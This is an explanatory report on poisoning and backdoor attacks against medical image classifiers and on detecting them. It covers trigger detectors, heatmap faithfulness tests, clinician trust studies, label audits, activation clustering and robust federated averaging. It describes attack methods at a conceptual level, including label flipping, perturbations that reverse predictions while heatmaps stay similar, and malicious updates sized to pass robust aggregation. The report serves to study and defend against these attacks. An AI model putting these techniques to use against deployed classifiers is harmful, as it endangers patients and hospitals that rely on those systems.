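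A third method, *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), makes one heatmap per class for each image and compares the heatmaps across classes. It needs only clean images, so it is more practical than waiting for a film that contains the trigger. Huang and colleagues expected the heatmap for the attacker's class to highlight a small, compact area that stayed the same from image to image, because the network had learned to respond to the trigger there. The method combines these properties into one number per class and computes an anomaly index, which is that number's distance from the median across classes divided by the typical distance. An index above 2 raises an alarm.

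On traffic signs, the index was 1.34 for a clean model, between 3.04 and 4.03 for models with a solid square trigger, and 2.24 when the trigger was a faint pattern covering the whole image. On handwritten digits, it was 1.77 for a clean model and at least 3.64 for backdoored ones. But Huang and colleagues report only one clean result for each dataset, and 1.77 is not far below the threshold. Estimating how often the method gives false alarms would require testing clean models trained from other seeds.

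The method would probably raise more false alarms on X-rays. In a classifier for fourteen diseases, the heatmap for an enlarged heart should highlight roughly the same area in every patient, so it might stand out even without an attack. A classifier with a single output for "abnormal" has no other classes to compare. The method also looks for the compact, unchanging mark of a trigger, which flipped labels don't produce.

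Explanations that score training images by their influence on the model, rather than scoring pixels, seem better suited to finding false labels. In *Responsibility* (2022), researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 clothing pictures and ranked the pictures by their effect on the network's first layer during training. Checking the pictures in this order uncovered the false labels sooner than checking them at random. Adebayo's group also found early results with this type of method promising.

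*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes CINCER, a system that applies the idea as new data arrives. When a new label conflicts with the model's prediction, CINCER finds the training examples that most support the prediction. A person can then correct the new label, the old ones or both, since earlier false labels may have caused the conflict. For a hospital, a ranked list of suspicious films is also easier to act on than a heatmap, because a radiologist can reread the films at the top. Random checking is easy to beat, though, and the clothing experiment doesn't show how well the ranking would work on X-rays.

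### When poisoned models are rare

When poisoned models are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, as in a search for triggered films. Suppose 1% of models are poisoned and a detector is right 80% of the time on both clean and poisoned ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 8 of the 10 poisoned ones and 198 of the 990 clean ones. Only 8 of its 206 alarms, or about 4%, would be true.

The thesis's detector might achieve an accuracy of about 80%. With an AUC of 0.86, it could correctly classify about 78% of both clean and poisoned models if its scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width. If the user raised the threshold so that only 1% of clean models set off an alarm, the detector would catch only about 21% of the poisoned models, and more than four in five alarms would still be false.

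A negative result is also less informative than it sounds. With the 80% detector, it lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1% to about 0.25%, but most of the reassurance comes from the low starting chance.

The detector would be more useful after some other warning. If a contractor's labels looked suspicious and the hospital put the chance of poisoning at 30%, an alarm from the detector would raise it to about 63%. That would justify having radiologists reread the contractor's films, which would cost much less than retraining the classifier from scratch.

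## How faithful are heatmaps to the model they explain?

A heatmap can reveal damage to a classifier only if it changes when the classifier changes, and some widely used methods produce heatmaps that barely change. When researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, two methods kept producing almost the same heatmaps. Another group altered chest X-rays so that a classifier's answers reversed while its heatmaps stayed similar. Neither result directly shows what happens in a poisoned model, but both make a normal-looking heatmap weak evidence that a classifier is sound.

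### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and made a new heatmap at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about its task, so if a method's heatmaps stay the same, they don't describe what the network learned.

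Heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers scrambled the network, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

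Input×gradient and Integrated Gradients heatmaps of a bird photograph still showed the bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the model's layers. But almost as soon as the scrambling began, the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, bore no relation to those in the original heatmaps.

The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose an image has three pixels with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and a simple model gives them weights of 2, −1 and 3. Input×gradient gives credits of 1.8, −0.1 and 0. If scrambling changes the weights to −1, 3 and 0.5, the credits become −0.9, 0.3 and 0. A heatmap that shows only the size of each credit ranks the pixels in the same order both times, even though scrambling reversed the order of the weights by size. On a chest X-ray, such a heatmap would tend to trace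 the bones and heart, which are bright, whatever the network had learned.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to poisoning. They shuffled all the training labels and trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing until the networks matched more than 95% of the false labels. The networks had memorised the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient heatmaps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's broke up into disconnected areas. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and Integrated Gradients and input×gradient still showed its shape clearly. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake heatmaps from the last two methods for those of a properly trained network.

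That is the most extreme form of label flipping, and an ordinary accuracy test would expose it immediately. Smaller attacks have less visible effects on heatmaps. In the later experiment with birds and dogs, where 10% of the labels were false, heatmaps from every method looked much like those of a clean network.

### Disputes about the scrambling test

The test can reward noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method which drew fresh random specks every time would get an excellent score. The usual measure, structural similarity, includes the factor

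(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns have a covariance of about zero. If each variance is 0.04 and C is 0.0009, the factor is 0.011, so the heatmaps count as completely different. Gradient heatmaps are naturally noisy, which may explain part of their good result.

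Binder and colleagues also tested how well each method finds the parts of an image that a trained network uses. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 most highlighted patches in each with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, input×gradient and Integrated Gradients. A method that had failed the scrambling test was therefore better than these three at finding the patches the network relied on.

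Their explanation is that scrambling leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no scrambled layer above them can respond to it either. Many networks, including ResNets, also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores.

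Strong signals also tend to persist through a layer whose weights have been randomized. Binder and colleagues calculate that if one group of values entering the layer is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of values, the weaker group will contribute more than the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. A faithful heatmap should therefore still somewhat resemble the original. They accept that heatmaps should change when the weights do, but they recommend using the test only to decide whether a method responds at all, not to rank the methods that do.

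The choice of images matters too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a heatmap could reasonably highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the right heatmap would differ between the two networks. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair according to whichever came from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained on this task, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. This evidence comes from example pictures, but it is enough to show that the method can respond to training.

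Chest X-rays are more like the digits than the pairs, because the lungs and heart are in roughly the same place on every film. A clean classifier and a poisoned one may both rely on those areas. If their heatmaps are similar, it could be because the method's output does not depend on the network, or because both networks use the same areas.

This dispute matters for the trigger experiments because guided backpropagation was the best method for most of the triggers planted in COVID-19 films. A grey square has sharp edges, so an edge detector would highlight it even if the classifier ignored it. But an edge detector would also highlight the ribs, so overlaps as high as 0.82 are hard to explain unless the method also responded to the backdoor. A hospital could check by making a heatmap of the same film with a clean classifier. If the square still stood out, the heatmap would not be evidence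 of a backdoor.

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) used scrambling as one of several tests. It also tested whether heatmaps located abnormalities, and whether they agreed between separately trained copies of a network and between different networks. All eight methods failed at least one test. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers of bone and joint images. Five methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, passed a sensitivity test, but none met all four of the study's criteria.

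A heatmap can fail such tests and still be faithful. Two copies of a classifier trained from different random seeds may rely on different features, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ.

### Opposite answers with similar heatmaps

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2023), Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered the X-rays and left the classifier unchanged. They trained a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121 to recognise five conditions on X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. For 202 test X-rays, they computed faint perturbations that reversed the classifier's answer while keeping the heatmap as close as possible to the original.

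Both classifiers had an AUC of 0.88 on the original films. The table gives the AUC on the altered films and the structural similarity between the old and new heatmaps, where 1 means identical. XRAI assigns credit to whole regions.

| Method | ResNet-152, AUC | ResNet-152, similarity | DenseNet-121, AUC | DenseNet-121, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
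| Input×gradient | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| XRAI | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

On the altered films, the classifiers scored nearly all diseased cases lower than nearly all healthy ones. In one example, the estimated probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 67.1% to 2%, yet the heatmaps highlighted similar areas.

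Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch by correlating the change in the prediction with the change in the heatmap. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always changed in step, but the highest for any method was 0.26.

They also did the reverse, altering films so that the heatmap moved towards a square in the top right corner while the prediction stayed the same. The AUC remained at 0.88, but the heatmaps' similarity to the originals was only 0.32 to 0.54. An attacker could use such images to make a hospital search for a backdoor that doesn't exist.

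The attack also had some effect on a commercial vendor's research prototype whose weights the researchers couldn't see. They computed the perturbations on their own networks, then ran the prototype on the altered films. Its average AUC fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its heatmaps stayed above 0.88.

The alterations were hard to see. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of films, each an original and an altered version, and picked out the altered film in 63 and 121 pairs. Guessing would give about 135. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the better score reflects greater experience, but even that score is below 135. The lower score is too low to be chance, so the radiologist who got it may have noticed a difference and mistaken the altered film for the original.

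A heatmap can stay the same and still be faithful. In the earlier two-pixel example of an adversarial perturbation, the altered image gets a lower score, but the gradient of the score is (2, −1) for both images. The gradient heatmap is right both times because it measures the model's sensitivity, which hasn't changed. The objection has less force against Integrated Gradients, whose credits must add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. If the score collapses, the total credit must change too, even if the picture looks much the same.

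All of these were evasion attacks, so they are little help in predicting how a poisoned classifier's heatmaps would look on ordinary films. Zhang and colleagues searched for perturbations that would leave each heatmap unchanged. Ordinary patients' films don't contain such perturbations, and poisoning changes the weights, which in the two-pixel classifier would also change the gradient heatmap. The experiments do show that a wrong answer can come with a normal-looking heatmap, so a hospital can't rule out poisoning because a classifier's heatmaps look normal. Researchers have also built models that behave incorrectly while producing normal-looking heatmaps.

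### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers often judge a medical heatmap by whether it highlights the disease. One benchmark tested seven methods this way, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on 668 CheXpert test films. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same films independently to provide a human standard. The benchmark measured the overlap between outlines and the hit rate, which is how often the most highlighted point fell inside the radiologists' outline.

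Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, but on average its overlap was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. Small, elongated and irregular findings were the hardest, as expected from such a coarse heatmap. Grad-CAM didn't clearly beat the radiologists' hit rate on any finding, but its overlap was higher than theirs on atelectasis and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Radiologists often disagree about where such findings end, and their best average overlap for any finding was only 0.72.

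A good classifier can still have poor heatmaps by this standard. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier's AUC was 0.969, but the most highlighted point fell on a device in only 35.5% of the films that contained one.

Such a miss could mean that the classifier found the device but the heatmap highlighted the wrong area. It could also mean that the heatmap is right and the classifier relied on something else that often accompanies devices, perhaps the way staff position very ill patients for an X-ray. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it compares the heatmap with the device's location, not with the parts of the image the classifier used. A hospital that guessed wrong might discard a sound classifier or keep using one that relied on a shortcut or a trigger.

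Some evidence suggests that poor heatmaps can result from the classifier rather than the heatmap method. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), six radiologists rated from 0 to 5 how well gradient-based heatmaps would guide a reader to the disease. They rated heatmaps from an adversarially trained network significantly higher than those from an ordinary one, which were almost useless. The researchers made the heatmaps the same way for both networks, so the improvement must have come from the network. A developer who used adversarial training to defend against poisoning might therefore get more readable heatmaps as well.

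### Artefacts that nobody suspected

Most tests of whether heatmaps expose an artefact, including the trigger experiments, use one the researchers already know about. Someone who does not already suspect an artefact has to notice that a heatmap looks wrong, and heatmaps look wrong very often. In the benchmark, which involved no attack, a rule to investigate every film whose most highlighted point missed the finding would have flagged almost two-thirds of the films with support devices.

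Some artefacts are also hard to recognise in a heatmap. Wienholt and colleagues cite COVID-19 classifiers that relied partly on the brightness of the film's borders. A heatmap might highlight those borders, but the reader would see nothing unusual there and could dismiss the highlight as noise.

Changing the image and watching the output is a more direct way to look for unknown shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2026) describes software that adds a realistic disease to a real, normal X-ray. The researchers gave both versions to existing classifiers and measured how the output for every condition changed. If adding an enlarged heart also raised the score for pneumonia, for example, the classifier might be using the enlarged heart as a shortcut to pneumonia. Some diseases do occur together, so the researchers compared the outputs with radiologists' readings of the altered X-rays. They also removed altered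 X-rays that looked unrealistic or showed a disease they hadn't intended to add.

The researchers used heatmaps after the outputs had already pointed to a problem, to check whether the added disease had changed the prediction. This order seems sensible, since knowing which output is suspicious leaves far fewer heatmaps to examine. But the method can find only shortcuts that involve something the software can add, so adding diseases wouldn't reveal a backdoor triggered by a small patch in the corner of the image.

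### Classifiers that explain themselves

Some researchers think the field should build classifiers whose workings are visible instead of explaining opaque networks after the fact. Wienholt and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that such after-the-fact explanations are misleading and unreliable. As described earlier, their classifier, MedicalPatchNet, scores 64 patches of a film separately and averages the scores.

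Its heatmap shows the patch scores themselves, with red for evidence of the disease, blue for evidence against it, and white for patches that hardly affect the result. It needs no gradients, baseline or choice of layer. To make the heatmap less blocky, the software can shift the X-ray slightly, score it again and average the results. This takes 16 runs with 16-pixel shifts and 4,096 with single-pixel shifts.

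MedicalPatchNet performed about as well as a standard network, although loss of accuracy is a common concern with such designs. It is probably weaker on findings that depend on comparing distant parts of the film. For example, doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the width of the chest, and no single patch contains both.

MedicalPatchNet also helps show whether the heatmap method or the classifier is responsible when a heatmap misses the disease. On the benchmark's outlines, its hit rate was higher than Grad-CAM's but still less than half. The heatmap uses the exact patch scores that the classifier averaged, so attribution errors can't explain the misses. Some patches were probably too large for a small abnormality, but in other cases the classifier must have found its strongest evidence outside the area that the radiologists outlined.

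The design would make it harder to reverse the model's prediction without changing the heatmap. For the predicted probability of a disease to fall from 67.1% to 2%, the score must fall by 4.6, and so must the average patch score. An attacker could spread that change evenly over all 64 patches, and software that rescaled the colours for each film would then hide it. With a fixed colour scale, much of the film would turn blue.

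A small trigger should be conspicuous for the same reason. To raise the film's score by 5, a trigger inside one patch would have to raise that patch's score by 320, which would stand out even to someone who wasn't looking for a backdoor. A warp that covered the whole film could produce the same increase by raising every patch's score by 5, so no single patch would stand out. Label flipping would be even harder to see, since the heatmap might only show weaker evidence over the diseased lung.

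## Would a radiologist notice from the heatmap that something is wrong?

Radiologists would often not notice. In experiments, doctors followed wrong advice from AI even when a heatmap highlighted an area of the film unrelated to the disease. Heatmaps do help people work with a good classifier, mainly because readers follow its correct answers more often. But even a heatmap that accurately reflects a damaged model works as a warning only if the reader looks at it, notices that it looks wrong and then distrusts the model's answer. None of these experiments used a poisoned classifier, but one came close.

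### Advice from a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well.

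The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

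| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained only about two of the eleven points they had lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps might have undone more than half the harm or made it worse. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

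This is the closest test of what would happen with a poisoned classifier, because the wrong answer and the heatmap came from the same faulty model. The participants weren't radiologists, who might be quicker to dismiss a pneumonia score based on the collarbones. But these heatmaps also made the error unusually easy to see. A classifier trained on flipped labels might still highlight the lungs, which would give the reader much less to notice.

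Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Someone who sees highlighted bones could conclude that the model is wrong, or that the model is sound and the heatmap represents it poorly. The second conclusion is reasonable, since the heatmaps of good classifiers often miss the disease.

### Better results with a sound classifier

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. Every radiologist saw a score from the same AI, and about half also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy X-rays, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them.

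Radiologists in both groups, with and without heatmaps, found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Going by the published averages, a typical radiologist wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of the 43 healthy films without heatmaps and about 10 with them.

Those with heatmaps followed correct advice more often (82.1% vs. 72.4%) but overruled wrong advice less often (50.8% vs. 57.7%). The second difference is uncertain because the AI's error rates imply that it was wrong on only five films, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference. This result isn't evidence that heatmaps help radiologists catch errors.

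The paper nevertheless concludes that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That was true only in its other experiment, where factory workers inspected circuit boards and heatmaps raised the share of wrong predictions they overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. A worker can probably see at once whether a highlighted component is missing, but a faint shadow on a lung is still ambiguous when highlighted. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes the general conclusion to explain the radiologists' improvement, although the radiologists' own results suggest the opposite. It is right to argue, more modestly, that heatmaps can be useful to doctors even if they can't reliably expose a model's shortcuts.

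A short calculation shows how the same heatmap can help overall and still fail as a warning. If the AI is right on a share p of films, the reader's accuracy is

p × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice overruled)

By the radiologists' figures, heatmaps raise a reader's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI is right on 90% of films and by 1.4 points when it is right on half. They lower accuracy when the AI is right on fewer than about 42%. If someone poisoned a classifier so that it was right on 90% of all films but on only 10% of those showing one disease, heatmaps would raise the reader's average accuracy while lowering accuracy on films of that disease by about 5 points. This assumes that readers trust the poisoned classifier as much as the sound one, which they might not if they noticed its errors.

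### Convincing heatmaps on wrong answers

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the quality of an explanation doesn't match the quality of the advice. The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 films with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how medically accurate each explanation was, but not how faithful it was to the model.

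Heatmaps helped when a good one accompanied a right answer or a poor one accompanied a wrong answer. When the heatmap's quality didn't match the answer's correctness, heatmaps lowered the participants' accuracy by 4.9 points. A trigger in the corner of a film should produce a wrong answer with a heatmap that clearly doesn't match the anatomy, which is one of the helpful combinations. Label flipping could produce a harmful one, a wrong answer with a heatmap that highlights a plausible part of the lung.

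When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. Yet participants liked text best and heatmaps least, and they thought the model with heatmaps was less accurate, although all four versions gave advice of the same quality. A hospital that chose explanations based on doctors' preferences could therefore choose the kind that makes errors hardest to catch.

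Physicians also seem to trust AI advice sooner when it comes with a box drawn around the suspected abnormality. The Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw boxes and others saw similar films from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar films. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, too small a difference to be meaningful. Physicians who saw boxes made up their minds sooner in both cases. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether boxes are worse than no explanation.

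One recent experiment found that heatmaps made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard scale of suspicion. When the AI's advice came first, radiologists followed the altered recommendations 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps.

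That is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to a poisoned model. The researchers altered the recommendation on the screen but not the model, so the heatmap could contradict the advice. A poisoned classifier produces both from the same damaged weights, so they may agree. The radiologists also read the mammograms with heatmaps last, at least a month after reading them with AI alone, so practice could account for some of the gain.

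Across medical imaging, heatmaps increase clinicians' trust more than they improve safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and just two of those found a benefit. Both used designs meant to make clinicians think harder, such as showing similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis, but they had only 16 and 10 participants.

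The review also discusses a larger experiment on mammograms, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, in which heatmaps that the researchers had designed by hand did not make 92 radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that, on average across several kinds of explanation, half of them trusted false AI diagnoses.

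Radiologists describe heatmaps as reassuring. One interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". That confidence is useful if the classifier is sound, but it also helps an attacker who has poisoned the classifier.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in an emergency department where 45 physicians saw an accurate classifier's predictions for COVID-19 with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. Because the physicians ignored the predictions, the classifier helped little, and a poisoned one would presumably have done little harm.

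### Recognising altered images

A radiologist might instead notice that someone has tampered with the image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested this in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), using mammograms rather than chest X-rays. They studied an evasion attack, not poisoning, and the readers saw no heatmaps.

The researchers trained a network to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. The altered images fooled a diagnostic classifier in 251 of the 363 cases (69.1%) it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging specialists judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed alongside, and took a second test on 440 new images.

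| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved with the training, which Zhou and colleagues consider promising, and the least experienced reader got worse. The reader with 13 years' experience caught more altered images, but mostly by calling more images fake, including real ones, and was no more accurate overall.

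Checking a training set for poison would be harder in some ways. These readers knew they were judging whether images were real, and half the images were altered, whereas a poisoned training set might contain one altered image in a hundred. The changes also involved visible tissue, but adversarial perturbations are much fainter, and label flipping doesn't change the images at all.

### Damage that builds up slowly

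Gradual poisoning should be especially hard for a radiologist to notice. This is an inference rather than an experimental result, as Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust an AI.

Each doctor sees only a small share of the classifier's errors. Suppose poisoning raises the classifier's miss rate for a disease from 10% to 20%, and a doctor reads 20 films showing that disease over several months. The classifier would miss four of them on average instead of two. But an unpoisoned classifier would miss four or more about 13% of the time, so the doctor would have little reason to suspect anything but bad luck.

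The doctor also has to notice the misses. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cancers. If a doctor caught 39% of the classifier's misses on chest X-rays too, the doubling would raise the number caught from about 0.8 to 1.6. The rest would pass as normal films unless the patient came back with worse symptoms, and even then the error would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

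The heatmap offers little help because a radiologist has nothing to compare it with, and heatmaps vary from patient to patient. If the highlighted area drifted slowly away from the disease over many model updates, a radiologist who saw only the latest model's heatmaps would have to remember earlier heatmaps of similar films to notice. Showing the old and new models' heatmaps side by side would make a change easier to see, but ordinary retraining can change heatmaps too.

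Radiologists may also keep trusting a classifier that was accurate at first after it starts making errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No group saw wrong suggestions from the start, so the experiment doesn't prove that the ten correct suggestions caused the later mistakes.

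Slow damage gives radiologists more time to become suspicious, and a specialist who sees one disease every day might notice a pattern that others miss. Pesapane's team suggests that radiologists read the film and record their impression before seeing the AI's answer. These records would preserve disagreements that a doctor might otherwise forget after accepting the AI's advice, and a hospital could count them across all its radiologists.

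## Which other checks detect or limit poisoning?

Checks on the training data and test performance catch most kinds of poisoning better than heatmaps do. Rechecking a sample of labels can expose label flipping, and testing on trustworthy films can expose a fall in accuracy. Backdoors are harder to catch. Some methods can find them or limit their effect, but these methods rely on assumptions that an attacker may be able to violate.

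### Where the films came from

A provenance record lists which hospital and scanner each film came from, who labelled it, and who has changed it since. The record doesn't detect poisoning itself, but it narrows the search once another check does. For example, if a classifier fails on one disease and a single contractor labelled most of the films for that disease, radiologists can reread that contractor's films first. NIST's 2025 taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) also describes poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered while the model is in use back to the malicious training examples.

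A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a different code. A hospital that stores the hashes when films arrive can recompute them before each training run to find any film altered in between. This takes very little computation, but it misses poison that was present before the hash was recorded. An insider who can edit both the films and the stored hashes can also hide a change, so different people should control them. Labels often sit in a separate spreadsheet or database, and hashing only the images would miss label flipping.

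### Reading a sample of labels again

Independent radiologists can reread some of the films and compare their readings with the labels. They will disagree with some labels even if nobody has tampered with the data. Abtahi and colleagues put disagreement among expert radiologists at about 3% to 5% of cases.

Suppose readers normally disagree with 4% of labels. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels at random, disagreement rises to about 13%, and a sample of roughly 50 films has an 80% chance of revealing the rise. If the attacker flips only 2%, disagreement rises to 5.8%, and it takes about 1,000 films to have the same chance of detecting it.

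Sampling each labeller's films separately can be much more efficient. If one contractor labelled a tenth of the films and was responsible for all of the 2% of labels that were flipped, then a fifth of that contractor's labels are false. Rereading 20 of the contractor's films would probably reveal the problem. Sampling each disease separately helps in the same way when the attacker has relabelled a single disease.

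Rereading X-rays to check their labels works far less well in a collection whose labels are already poor. The radiologist in Jang's study agreed with only about two-thirds of the NIH labels. With that much existing disagreement, detecting an extra 2% of randomly flipped labels would take tens of thousands of readings. Rereading also can't detect altered pixels if the labels are still correct.

### Filters that look inside the network

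A backdoored network can give the same answer because of signs of disease or because of the trigger. Activation clustering is meant to detect this difference. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training film through it, and records the activations, the numbers that one of its later layers produces. For each label, an algorithm then groups films with similar activations.

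For example, suppose one of these numbers responds to cloudy areas in the lung and another to a patch in the corner. Real pneumonia films might have values near (5, 0), and healthy films that an attacker has marked and relabelled as pneumonia might have values near (1, 6). The network classifies both groups as pneumonia, but their values are far apart. A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the films that lie furthest along it.

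According to NIST, filters of this kind work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks. Both methods failed against backdoors in malware detectors when the attacker had left the labels correct. They also require training the model twice, once to obtain the activations and again after removing the suspicious films.

The filters can also remove unpoisoned films. For example, films of a collapsed lung without a chest drain might form a separate group because the network recognises collapsed lungs partly by the drain. Deleting that group would make the classifier worse for the patients who most need it, so someone has to look at the films before discarding them.

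Other filters are better suited to label flipping. One compares each label with the labels of similar examples. Another adds training examples one at a time and rejects any that lower accuracy. The second approach would require thousands of training runs for a deep network with thousands of films, and a single film would rarely change accuracy measurably.

### Robust averaging

When several hospitals train a shared model, the server can combine their updates in a way that limits any one hospital's influence. Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 5.00 to the same weight, and the last is malicious. The plain average is 1.08. The median is 0.11, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another rule, Krum, selects the update closest to its neighbours.

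Robust averaging works best against crude attacks. If the malicious hospital sends 0.05 instead of 5.00, its value looks plausible, and the median is 0.10 rather than the 0.105 it would be without that hospital. This changes the weight only slightly, but the attacker can repeat it in every round. NIST warns that attackers can evade most of these defences by designing their updates to stay within the limits.

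An honest hospital's updates can also look like an attacker's. If only one of the five hospitals treats many patients with a rare disease, its updates will differ from the others, and the median may exclude them. Even without an attack, the shared model would then be worse at recognising that disease.

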